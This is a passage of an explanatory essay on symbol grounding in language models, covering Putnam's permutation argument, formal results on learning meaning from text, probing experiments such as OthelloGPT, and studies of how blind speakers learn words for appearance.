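| Model trained on images | Some, if it learns perceptual categories | No automatic gain | Borrowed from more kinds of content | Profiles may include visual features | Perhaps more direct causal grounding |
| Agent with tools | No gain from text-only tools | No gain from tool use alone | Borrowed from more content | New information for existing profiles | More direct if tools measure the world |
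| Robot | The most promising case | A gain if training depends on its actions | Not genuine in present robots | Profiles may include its own actions | The most direct causal grounding |

A text-only pretrained model is connected to apples indirectly, through people who ate them and wrote about them, but it is trained only to predict text. *Post-training* changes what is rewarded, so that an answer saying apples grow on trees is preferred to one saying they grow underground. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this the decisive step toward grounding, even though the model gains no new senses. Floridi and colleagues think it can at most make the model more reliable, because people still judge the answers.

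Images bring in the perceptual categories that Harnad wanted. CLIP, a 2021 model, learned to match pictures with their captions, which requires distinguishing pictures of apples from pictures of pears. Coelho Mollo and Millière still doubt that it represents apples, because its training rewards correct matches and sets no further standard that depends on the world. This seems too strict, since recognizing apples is an efficient way to match captions, just as tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves in Othello. Other systems attach an image network to a language model whose weights stay fixed, so the images add nothing to whatever grounding the language model already had. Floridi and colleagues object to both designs because they regard photographs as more human-made content.

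An agent with tools can look up today's price of apples, so its answer can change when the price does. Floridi and colleagues reply that a search result is only more text for the model to process. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's criterion, using the tool changes nothing by itself, but training the agent on whether its actions succeeded could give its states new functions. In their blog post, they ask whether the content in such a system would belong to the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

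In SayCan, a 2022 robot system, a language model divides an instruction such as "fetch the apple" into steps, and a separate controller moves the robot. The engineers did not retrain the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to the language model's grounding. RT-2, from 2023, is a model that handles images and language and was trained further to produce a robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such training can strengthen grounding. They find newer systems of this kind, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, especially interesting because their training connects perception, action and success.

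However, RT-2 learned largely by imitating recorded demonstrations. If imitating successful actions is enough to give a robot's internal states functions that involve the world, then predicting text that people wrote because it was true might do the same for a pretrained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière would have to explain why training on successful actions provides grounding that training on true text doesn't, or accept that pretraining grounds more than they claim.

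Floridi and colleagues think present robots also fall short, because they process sensor data but lack the experience people have. They leave open whether a much richer connection between sensing and action could be enough. Like Durt's claim about cameras and motors, their objection depends on what experience adds to the signals a brain receives. If experience adds consciousness, the objection doesn't show that a robot's states fail to refer to apples, unless reference requires consciousness.

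Even a robot with well-grounded states might not have our concept of an apple. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training may favor states that track features useful for prediction, reward or control, and that these features may not match any human category. A state that helps a robot pick up apples might track round things of a certain size and firmness, and respond the same way to a tennis ball.

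## Mathematical results on what text alone can fix

Hilary Putnam used simple logic to prove that even a complete list of the true sentences of English would not settle what its words refer to. Other proofs concern what a learner could work out from text, and some are more favorable to language models.

### The permutation argument

A simple language might have three names and one relation, "is west of". In the standard interpretation, each name refers to the usual city. A second interpretation assigns each name a different city and changes the relation so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

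| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon | Madrid |
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Lisbon |
| "is west of" | Lisbon–Madrid, Lisbon–Paris, Madrid–Paris | Madrid–Paris, Madrid–Lisbon, Paris–Lisbon |

"Madrid is west of Paris" is true in the standard interpretation. In the permuted one, it is about Paris and Lisbon, and it is still true because Paris–Lisbon is on the new list. "Paris is west of Madrid" is false in the standard interpretation, and it is also false in the permuted one because Lisbon–Paris is not on the new list.

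Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. If π is the permutation, R the old relation and R* the new one, then

(a, b) ∈ R if and only if (π(a), π(b)) ∈ R*

so no simple sentence changes from true to false or back. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth of the sentences they combine, and "every" and "some" still range over the same three cities. Three cities allow six permutations, including the one that changes nothing, and n objects allow n!.

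The same trick works on a whole language. In Tim Button's summary, *The Model-Theoretic Argument* (PhilPapers), "cat" ends up applying to cherries. Putnam used the argument against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is however we think about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wanted to force realists either to accept massive indeterminacy of reference or to claim that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false. He did not himself accept that reference is so indeterminate.

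The mathematician Max Newman raised a related objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who held that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from science. Newman pointed out that if we know only that *some* relation gives a collection a certain structure, we know little more than how many members it has. Any three things stand in some relation with the structure of "is west of", because any list of pairs counts as a relation. For the same reason, the claim that a language model's vectors share the structure of the world is empty unless we specify which relations in the world we mean.

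If signs have only their relations to one another, nothing in the system makes "Madrid" stand for Madrid and not for Paris. Structuralists can accept this, because the permutation leaves every implication between sentences intact. The proof also applies to human language, and people do refer to Madrid. It therefore shows that something besides those relations must fix what the signs refer to, not that a system of related signs never refers.

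Causes are one candidate for what fixes reference. The people who wrote "Madrid" in the training text were mostly responding to Madrid, not to Paris. In 1984, David Lewis proposed another candidate, arguing that words tend to refer to natural kinds and relations. Being west of something is a natural relation, while the permuted relation is an arbitrary list. Putnam answered that "Reference depends on causes" is just one more sentence, and that we can permute what "causes" refers to as well. But his critics were appealing to causation itself, not to a sentence about it. Their reply is good, though it relies on facts that no pattern of words contains. Those facts could still help fix what a text-only model's words refer to, because its training text has a causal history.

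A permutation of the words is much easier to recover than a permutation of the objects. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) proves that an ideal model that knows the statistics of a language can predict text in which someone has secretly swapped all the symbols, after seeing enough of that text. This is code breaking, which matches symbols with other symbols, not with objects.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) comes closer to matching words with things. It aligned text models with image models without using any captioned pictures, by looking for a match between the similarities in the text models and those in the image models. The aligned models then sorted photographs into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. This is consistent with Putnam's argument, because the method relies on a specific relation, similarity between images, which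 the image models learned from photographs, so text alone did not produce the match.

### Learning from assertions

Bender and Koller allowed that unit tests might give a learner of Java some access to meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, investigated how much such tests could teach an ideal learner. They used three definitions:

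- An *assertion* states that two expressions have the same value in a certain context, for instance that 2+6 equals 8. The learner may ask about any two expressions in any context, and always gets the right answer.
- A learner *emulates* a language if it can use these answers to give every expression a representation that a second program can rely on. The second program cannot ask anything, but must always be able to tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value there.
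- A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of numerals are like this. Computer code usually is not, because x may be 2 in one place and 5 in another.

The positive theorem is that a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language. To represent 2+6, it checks all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one that equals 2+6, then records that string's position. The search always ends because it eventually reaches "2+6" itself. Two expressions have the same value exactly when they get the same position. However, the learner cannot tell the value from the position. If we permuted the values, as we did the cities, every representation would stay the same.

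The negative theorem concerns short programs that contain a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M. Suppose M is infinite, so the answer is always "True". The learner can ask about only finitely many values of n before it settles on its representations. If the largest was 1,000, it would have received the same answers with M = 1,001, and so produced the same representations. But at n = 1,001 the check is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so no learner can emulate the languages for all values of M.

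Brandom's child, who might be following the rule "add up to 100, and after that always answer 5", raises the same problem. Someone who ran the program a finite number of times could not rule out a larger M either, so the problem is not specific to learning from text. The theorem also requires perfection in infinitely many contexts. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find where the answers change.

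Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages. English is not strongly transparent, so the positive theorem does not cover it. Their framework also lets an expression's value depend only on the surrounding text, while the reference of "that" can depend on what is in the room. They expect such dependence to make learning harder. Real corpora contain false statements, and a model in pretraining cannot choose its questions. On the other hand, the definition of emulation allows no mistakes, while people understand English despite making some.

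### Recovering entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, argue that text contains evidence of entailment because people avoid saying what their listeners already know. They imagine speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it, and a language model that has learned the exact probability of every text. According to their theorem, x entails y if and only if

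p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and "stop" marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is redundant after x if it is as unlikely to follow x as to follow itself.

Suppose John has either no cat, an orange cat or a black cat, with equal probability. After each sentence, a speaker may stop, which has a weight of 1, or add another true sentence. Adding a sentence has a weight of ½, to account for the effort, multiplied by the square of the factor by which the sentence raises the probability the listener assigns to the truth.

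After "John has an orange cat", the sentence "John has a cat" adds no information, so its weight and the left side of the equation are both ½. Repeating "John has a cat" adds no information either, so the right side is also ½. Because the two sides are equal, the test correctly identifies an entailment.

In the other order, "John has a cat" leaves the listener undecided between orange and black. Adding "John has an orange cat" would double the probability the listener gives to the truth, so that sentence has a weight of ½ × 2² = 2. Only half of the speakers can truthfully add it, so the left side is 1. The right side is still ½, so the test correctly gives no entailment.

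The "if" half of the theorem, which goes from the equation to entailment, is less secure. The test can wrongly indicate entailment for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other, according to an erratum mentioned in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It can also fail in our example. If the speakers cared less about information and we did not square the factor, both sides of the equation would be ½, and "John has a cat" would seem to entail that the cat is orange.

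Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that, if probabilities come from counting sentences in a corpus, the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences to work on four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. A language model might do better, since it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove more generally that ideal probabilities determine a relation such as entailment whenever any two candidate interpretations that disagree about it would give some text different probabilities. If speakers of English meet this condition, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, which has different meanings but identical statistics, must have the same entailments as English, although its names could still refer to different things.

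#### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labeled. The probabilities carried information about entailment, and better models generally gave a clearer signal. But on the broad collections of sentences, entailed continuations tended to be more likely than others, the opposite of the prediction. The prediction mostly held for sentences about numbers and for those with "and" or "or".

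Merrill and colleagues then examined sentences from six collections of human writing. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of them followed from the five sentences before, while the theory would allow perhaps 0.001%. Many repeated something for emphasis, as when a restaurant reviewer complained of a lemon in a beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others summed up a review or drew the conclusion of an argument. A model of speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something did not explain the reversal. A model of speakers who first explain and then conclude might, but Merrill and colleagues do not have a full account, and the language models' probabilities may also be systematically wrong.

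So the models had learned something about entailment, but not for the reason the theorem gave. The researchers also needed people's labels to find out whether a high or a low score indicated entailment. Someone with only the probabilities could have mistaken the redundant sentences for the informative ones.

### A claimed proof that symbols cannot ground themselves

Liu (2025), in *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding*, claims to prove that a purely symbolic system cannot establish its own meaning. In Liu's framework, each symbol s has a set of symbols that define it, and those have definitions in turn. C(s) contains s and everything we reach by following these definitions. Some symbols may belong to a grounding set G, which means that they get their meaning from outside. A symbol is groundable if and only if

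C(s) ∩ G ≠ ∅

A system is purely symbolic if G is empty. No symbol in such a system is groundable, because nothing can overlap with an empty set. This follows directly from the definitions, but it does not settle the question for language models, because the dispute is over whether G is empty for them. Someone who thinks that training text connects a model's words with the world will say that G is not empty.

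Liu adds an argument modeled on Gödel's, about a sentence P that is equivalent to "P is not groundable". If P is not groundable, the system proves a sentence that has no foundation. Liu calls this a "rupture", but it is not a contradiction. By Liu's definition, nothing in a purely symbolic system is groundable, including every theorem it proves, so P is not special. The system can consistently classify every sentence as not groundable.

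Liu also argues that any system with a fixed, finite G can prove a sentence that it cannot ground. This proof assumes that a groundable sentence must be true, but the words of a false sentence, such as "There are no horses", can be grounded. The definition is also too broad, because it requires only one grounded symbol. "Zebra", defined as "striped horse", would be groundable even if nothing connected "striped" with stripes.

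*An Algorithmic Information-Theoretic Perspective on the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Liu, 2025), a follow-up, redefines grounding as compression and argues that a symbolic system cannot ground most possible worlds because they are random. But a person who can see and touch things could not compress a random world either.

### What one utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how often anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone. It depends on H(M | U), the uncertainty about the meaning M that remains once we know the utterance U. This has two parts:

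H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part remains even when we also know the context C, while knowing C would remove the second. For example, if an utterance leaves two meanings equally likely, no amount of training will let anyone who has only the utterance choose the right one more than half the time.

Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, so the words for "have chewing gum?" can mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of them with a dropped pronoun, and tried to recover the intended pronoun from the internal states of six models. Under the theory, the highest possible score was about 93%. No model scored much above 85%, which is the score of a simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I".

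A person who saw only one subtitle would face the same limit. The context in the theorem also includes earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally receives. The result therefore limits what a single utterance reveals about speaker meaning. It leaves open whether a model can learn sentence meaning, since a model could know that the Mandarin sentence may be about either person. Floridi and colleagues conclude from similar ambiguity in prompts that a safe answer contains only what is true in every situation that could have led someone to type the prompt.

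Other recent theorems are more positive. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between the internal concepts of two agents who have learned about the same environment. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) examines when predicting the next token can recover the hidden concepts behind a text. Under its assumptions, those concepts can be recovered only up to an equivalence class, a set of alternatives that the text cannot be used to distinguish, such as permuted interpretations.

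### From ideal learners to trained networks

An impossibility theorem applies to a trained network only if the network faces the task in the theorem, and users don't need a chatbot to be right about infinitely many values of n. A possibility theorem shows only that some learner can succeed. The learner used in the proof goes through all possible strings, and training may not produce anything that works as well.

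Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this on a small language of logic with "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". They trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on equations between sentences with the same truth value. A simple classifier using the network's internal states then identified whether two new sentences were equivalent with 98.8% accuracy. A classifier using an untrained network's states did no better than chance. When they made the language non-transparent, by letting a symbol's value depend on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%. The theorems do not predict this drop, because a non-transparent language can still be possible to emulate.

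The theorem assumes an ideal learner that always gets correct answers about equality, but a network has to learn from examples what "=" means. The result also depended on including equations of the form a = a and those that repeated another equation in reverse. When Wu and colleagues left these out, accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance.

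## Experiments on what models represent inside

The classifier that recognized equivalent logic sentences from a network's internal states was a *probe*, the most common tool for finding out what such states contain. Researchers train a probe, usually a weighted sum or a very small network, to predict some feature from the numbers inside a larger network, then test it on new cases.

A successful probe shows only that a state carries information about a feature. To represent the feature, the state must also affect what the network does. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers train a probe to tell whether the subject is singular or plural. To test whether the model uses that information, they *intervene*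 by erasing or changing it and checking whether verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. In a 2022 experiment, erasing it impaired agreement.

A representation must also be able to be wrong, so a state could pass both tests and still be only a link in a causal chain, like a gear in a clock. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and changing the state to singular corrects the verb, Millière and Buckner would regard the error as a likely misrepresentation. But this check assumes that the state is supposed to track number. The experiment cannot establish what the state is supposed to track, which teleosemantics derives from the history of training.

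Probes can also succeed because the input gives the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rechecked several well-known results. One set of probes had identified users' age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal states with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversations scored 92–98%, because the conversations contained deliberate clues. Garg therefore compares each probe with a *floor*, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a *ceiling*, which is what the whole input could predict:

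share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.9 has recovered half of the available range when the floor is 0.8, and none of it when the floor is 0.9. This measures only what information is present, so interventions are still needed to test whether the model uses it.

### A board inside a network

The best-studied example is a small network that learned the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current color of each disc.

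In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network with GPT's architecture on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data stated the rules or which squares were next to each other. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

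They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Weighted-sum probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Slightly more complex probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this internal state, Li and colleagues altered it until the probe's output changed to a different color for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the network wrongly included or left out an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, and the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. These cases are especially good evidence because the network could not have memorized the right moves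 for them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the simplest probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent ("mine" or "yours"), not whether it is black or white. A "mine" disc is black on odd moves and white on even ones, and no weighted sum can work out the color from whose disc it is and whether the move is odd or even. Weighted-sum probes trained to find "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a single vector to the network's states at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

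Garg's floor supports their explanation. A method that knows who placed each disc but ignores later color changes correctly labels 80% of squares as black, white or empty. The weighted-sum probe for those labels gets only 74%. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor is 81% and the probe gets 99%, so the network must have computed the effects of the color changes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board.

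Even in Othello, a network can contain information without using it. In 2024, Millière and Buckner discussed experiments in which shallow Othello networks represented the state of the board but did not use it to choose moves, while deeper networks did use it.

The board represented inside the original network does not explain everything the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates the board and then works out the legal moves from it. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a shortcut could work. Altering the represented board still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the network combines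 the board with shortcuts. Millière and Buckner describe research suggesting that the network computes the board itself with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that the Othello work supports the conclusion that language models build world models, and he connected this to understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses a representation of the board, but points out that a system can reason well with one map without being able to make another. Millière and Buckner say there is also no evidence that the network plays out future moves to find a winning plan.

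### Programs that move a robot

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for something similar in computer code. Their programs use five commands to move and turn a robot on an 8×8 grid and make it put down or pick up markers. The training text was 500,000 random programs, each preceded by five pairs of grids showing the situation before and after the program ran, but not the steps in between.

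After training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to find three things about the robot after each command the network wrote: its direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. The most complex probe averaged 82.3% accuracy, and the simplest averaged 63.2%.

This might only show that the network stores the commands and that the probe learns to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. One version swapped "turn right" and "turn left", and in another "turn right" meant "move". They then trained new probes to find where the robot would have been under the new meanings. If the network stored only the commands, these probes should have done equally well. With the most complex probe, accuracy fell to 80.6% for the first version and 76.1% for the second.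 With a simpler probe, it fell from 79.1% to 76.7% and 66.7%.

The pattern suggests that the network's states follow the real meanings of the commands, although some of the drops are slight. Jin and Rinard never altered the states to see whether the programs changed, so the experiment provides evidence that the states contain this information but not that the network uses it. The experiment also bears on Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests, which covered only learners equipped to recognize the tests. Jin and Rinard's network received examples much like unit tests, but it was not equipped to recognize them as tests and was trained only to predict the next token.

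### Good predictions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an imaginary game to show that accurate predictions do not guarantee an accurate model of the world. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks one at random will almost always make a legal move, even though it has no information about the position.

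Vafa and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, such as "north, east, north". Some were trained on the shortest routes, some on the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and some on random walks. The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether a network allows the same continuations after both. A perfect score is 1. The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by randomly replacing some of their turns with other legal ones.

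| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location found by a probe | Compression score | Valid routes with 1% detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | About 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The street map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's directions contained streets that had impossible orientations and would have needed flyovers. Adding random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the flaws in the network's map.

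The results depend heavily on the training data. The Othello network trained on random games passed the compression test and a related test of whether it distinguished different positions. A network trained on championship games failed both, and Vafa and colleagues found that detours made it fail immediately. Random games include many positions that experts avoid. Ordinary text may be more like championship games in this respect, since people write for particular purposes.

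Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often allowed different further clues after each, so its compression score was only 0.21. No model scored above 0.53. All eight are much weaker than today's models, so the scores are better evidence that a model can solve problems and still be incoherent than that current models are incoherent.

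*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) applies a different test to a network trained to predict the orbits of planets. The network predicted orbits very well. It was then trained on a small amount of data about the force on a planet at each point. If it had already learned something like Newton's mechanics, its other force predictions should have followed Newton's laws. But a program that searched for the formula behind those predictions found a nonsensical law.

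This shows that the network had not found Newton's explanation, but not that it had no states about planets. Kepler correctly described planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them with a law of gravitation, and Kepler's descriptions were still about planets.

### Colors, places and truth

Some of the clearest results for models trained on ordinary text concern words for colors and places. A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others found that the arrangement of color words inside language models partly matches a color space based on human perception. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that larger models could connect words like "north" with locations on grids described in text, across different layouts.

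Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of places. Their probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the model's internal states for its name. But names contain clues to location, since a town whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe. Garg found that short sequences of letters in the names explain 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide and 46% in the United States. The probes still explained 63–77% of the remaining variation. For places within New York City, the letters explain 33% of the variation and the probes 22–36%, so there is no good evidence that the model represents where places are within the city.

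Kim adds that Llama 2 also represents historical dates, and that intervening on the relevant neurons had systematic effects. Unlike the probes alone, the interventions provide some evidence that the model uses these representations.

Researchers have also looked for an internal state that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers reached 97% accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translation, where Garg's baseline is no better than chance. But Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which probes trained on statements did worse than chance on their negations, as if they were detecting something like "simple positive sentence" instead of truth. A probe can therefore find a real pattern other than the one its designers wanted. Training on both positive and negative sentences about cities seems to fix the problem, since those probes scored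 96–99% on negated sentences about translation.

### Agreement between text and image models

Minyoung Huh and others proposed in 2024 that models that learn from different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, an idea they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. For example, a text model might place "cat" near "dog" and far from "truck", and an image model might arrange pictures of these things similarly.

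*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) extends the comparison between models from the information they represent to how they use it. For each word, the researchers found the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a single rotation that turns one model's vectors into another's, fitting it on only some of the words. They took a word's vector from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the internal representation of part of an image in a model that handles both images and text. The second model then reported a different object in that part of the image, and the effect did not spread to the rest.

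This is strong evidence that the two models use similar internal directions for the same things, but weaker evidence that pictures and text independently lead to the same structure, because the second model had also learned from text.

Critics have narrowed the original hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares 204 pairs of image and text models and corrects for chance similarity. It then finds little evidence that the models' overall arrangements converge as they grow, but items that one model places close together still tend to be close together in the other. For language models alone, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from their shared design. Shared design is less likely to explain the matching neighbors across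 text and images, because an untrained network has no information about which words go with which pictures.

Kim argues that the world best explains the agreement because it is the only thing that separately trained models have in common. But their training data also reflects human choices about what to photograph and what to write about, so the agreement could partly reflect human interests. For example, cats may appear near sofas in both photos and text because people like to photograph and describe them there.

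### Concepts shared across languages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced *circuits*, the parts of a network that together produce a particular output, in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some internal features, including ones related to smallness and to opposites, were active in all three languages, while others determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language.

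The intervention shows that the model uses the shared features. If it had learned a separate network of word associations for each language, the same replacement would probably not have worked in all three. But the researchers traced the circuits in a simplified substitute for the model, so their description of the mechanism is approximate.

### How words become connected to scenes

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied how a connection between a scene and a word develops during training. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so "book" in a note and "book" in speech were as different to the network as any other two words.

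After training, a note about a book made the spoken word "book" more predictable than a note about a toy did. At first, this effect was greatest for pairs of tokens that often occurred close together, but later it grew while becoming less correlated with how often they did so. Wu and colleagues traced the effect to a few *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention. Switching off these heads raised the right word's average *surprisal* (−log P, a measure of how unexpected it was) from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads barely changed it, to 4.76.

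They acknowledge that this version can be seen as connecting symbols with other symbols, because the notes are also text. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs, which they processed with a network trained only on images. Switching off the heads that carried information from the relevant part of the picture raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The photograph version comes much closer to what Harnad meant by grounding, but it doesn't explain what makes the image network's states about books.

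### Why a match in structure does not settle content

The three main positions on meaning lead to different conclusions about the same experiments. A structuralist looks for the right relations among a model's internal states, and a teleosemanticist asks what training selected those states to do. A skeptic doubts that either the relations or the selected function gives a model meaning of its own.

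| Result | Structuralist | Teleosemanticist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | The network has learned the relations that make up the game | Training selected the states for tracking the position, so they can misrepresent it | The network has the form of a game, and people interpret it as one |
| Robot programs | The network has learned how commands combine | The states may represent the robot's position, if the network uses them | The grids are more symbols |
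| Taxi routes | The network lacks the structure of the city | Some states may still represent local turns | Fluent output conceals a lack of understanding |
| Planetary orbits | The network has learned patterns of motion but not of force | Training rewarded correct positions, not correct forces | Prediction is not explanation |
| Colors, places and dates | Relations among words mirror relations among things | Predicting words may not give states the function of tracking things | The writers saw the colors and knew the geography |
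| States for truth | The model distinguishes two classes of sentences | Training that rewards accuracy could make truth their content | A label for true sentences is not a grasp of truth |
| Text and image models | Different data lead to partly the same relations | Similarity by itself gives a state no function | Shared design and human choices may explain it |
| Concepts across languages | A concept is a position that several languages share | The shared features have a function in answering questions | People gave the words their meaning in all three languages |
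| Words and scenes | The network has learned a relation between two sets of signs | Training selected the heads for using the scene to predict speech | The notes are text, and the photographs mean something only to people |

Matches in structure are easy to find, as Newman's objection showed. Millière and Buckner therefore require that a system's success depend on exploiting the match. The Othello network meets this requirement, because altering its internal representation of the board changes its moves to fit the altered board.

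But even when a network uses the match between its internal states and a board, those states can also match something else. For example, a hotel could have 64 rooms, each with a lamp that can be off, red or blue. Guests switch on lamps according to the rules of Othello, and a clerk records the number of each room where they do. A network trained on the clerk's records could end up with exactly the same weights as the Othello network, and would then give the same results in every probe and intervention. Nothing inside it would determine whether its states were about discs or lamps. The question is even harder for the original network, because a computer generated its 20 million games and nobody placed a disc.

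A structuralist can reply that both networks represent the same abstract pattern and that there is nothing more to represent. This is plausible for a game but less so for Madrid, which is a particular city and not just anything with the right relations to other places. A teleosemanticist would say that the networks' states have different contents because training selected them on records of different things.

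The same limit applies to the maps of places in Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark trained their probes on real latitudes and longitudes, which people had already matched to the place names. The experiments show that the model's states contain much of the geography, but the link between the name "Madrid" and the city came from the researchers' labels and, before that, from the people who wrote the training text.

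## People who learn words without the experience

Interventions can show that a network uses a representation of color, but not whether it lacks anything because it has never seen color. People blind from birth offer a way to approach that question. They use words like "yellow" and "sparkle" all their lives, and must have learned them largely from what other people say. John Locke thought that no explanation could teach such a person what color is. He supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean the flower's texture, as Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) recount in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*.

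### What blind speakers know about appearance

In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people about verbs for perceiving and for giving off light or sound. The two groups drew the same distinctions, separating intense, prolonged staring from brief peeking, and a bright, repeated flash from a faint, steady glow.

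Knowledge of how things look is less uniform. Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by shape, by skin texture and by color. The table compares the two groups' sortings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement in order and 0 for no relation. The last column shows how consistently sighted people described their piles, from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same words every time).

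| Sorted by | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Consistency of sighted people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.47 |

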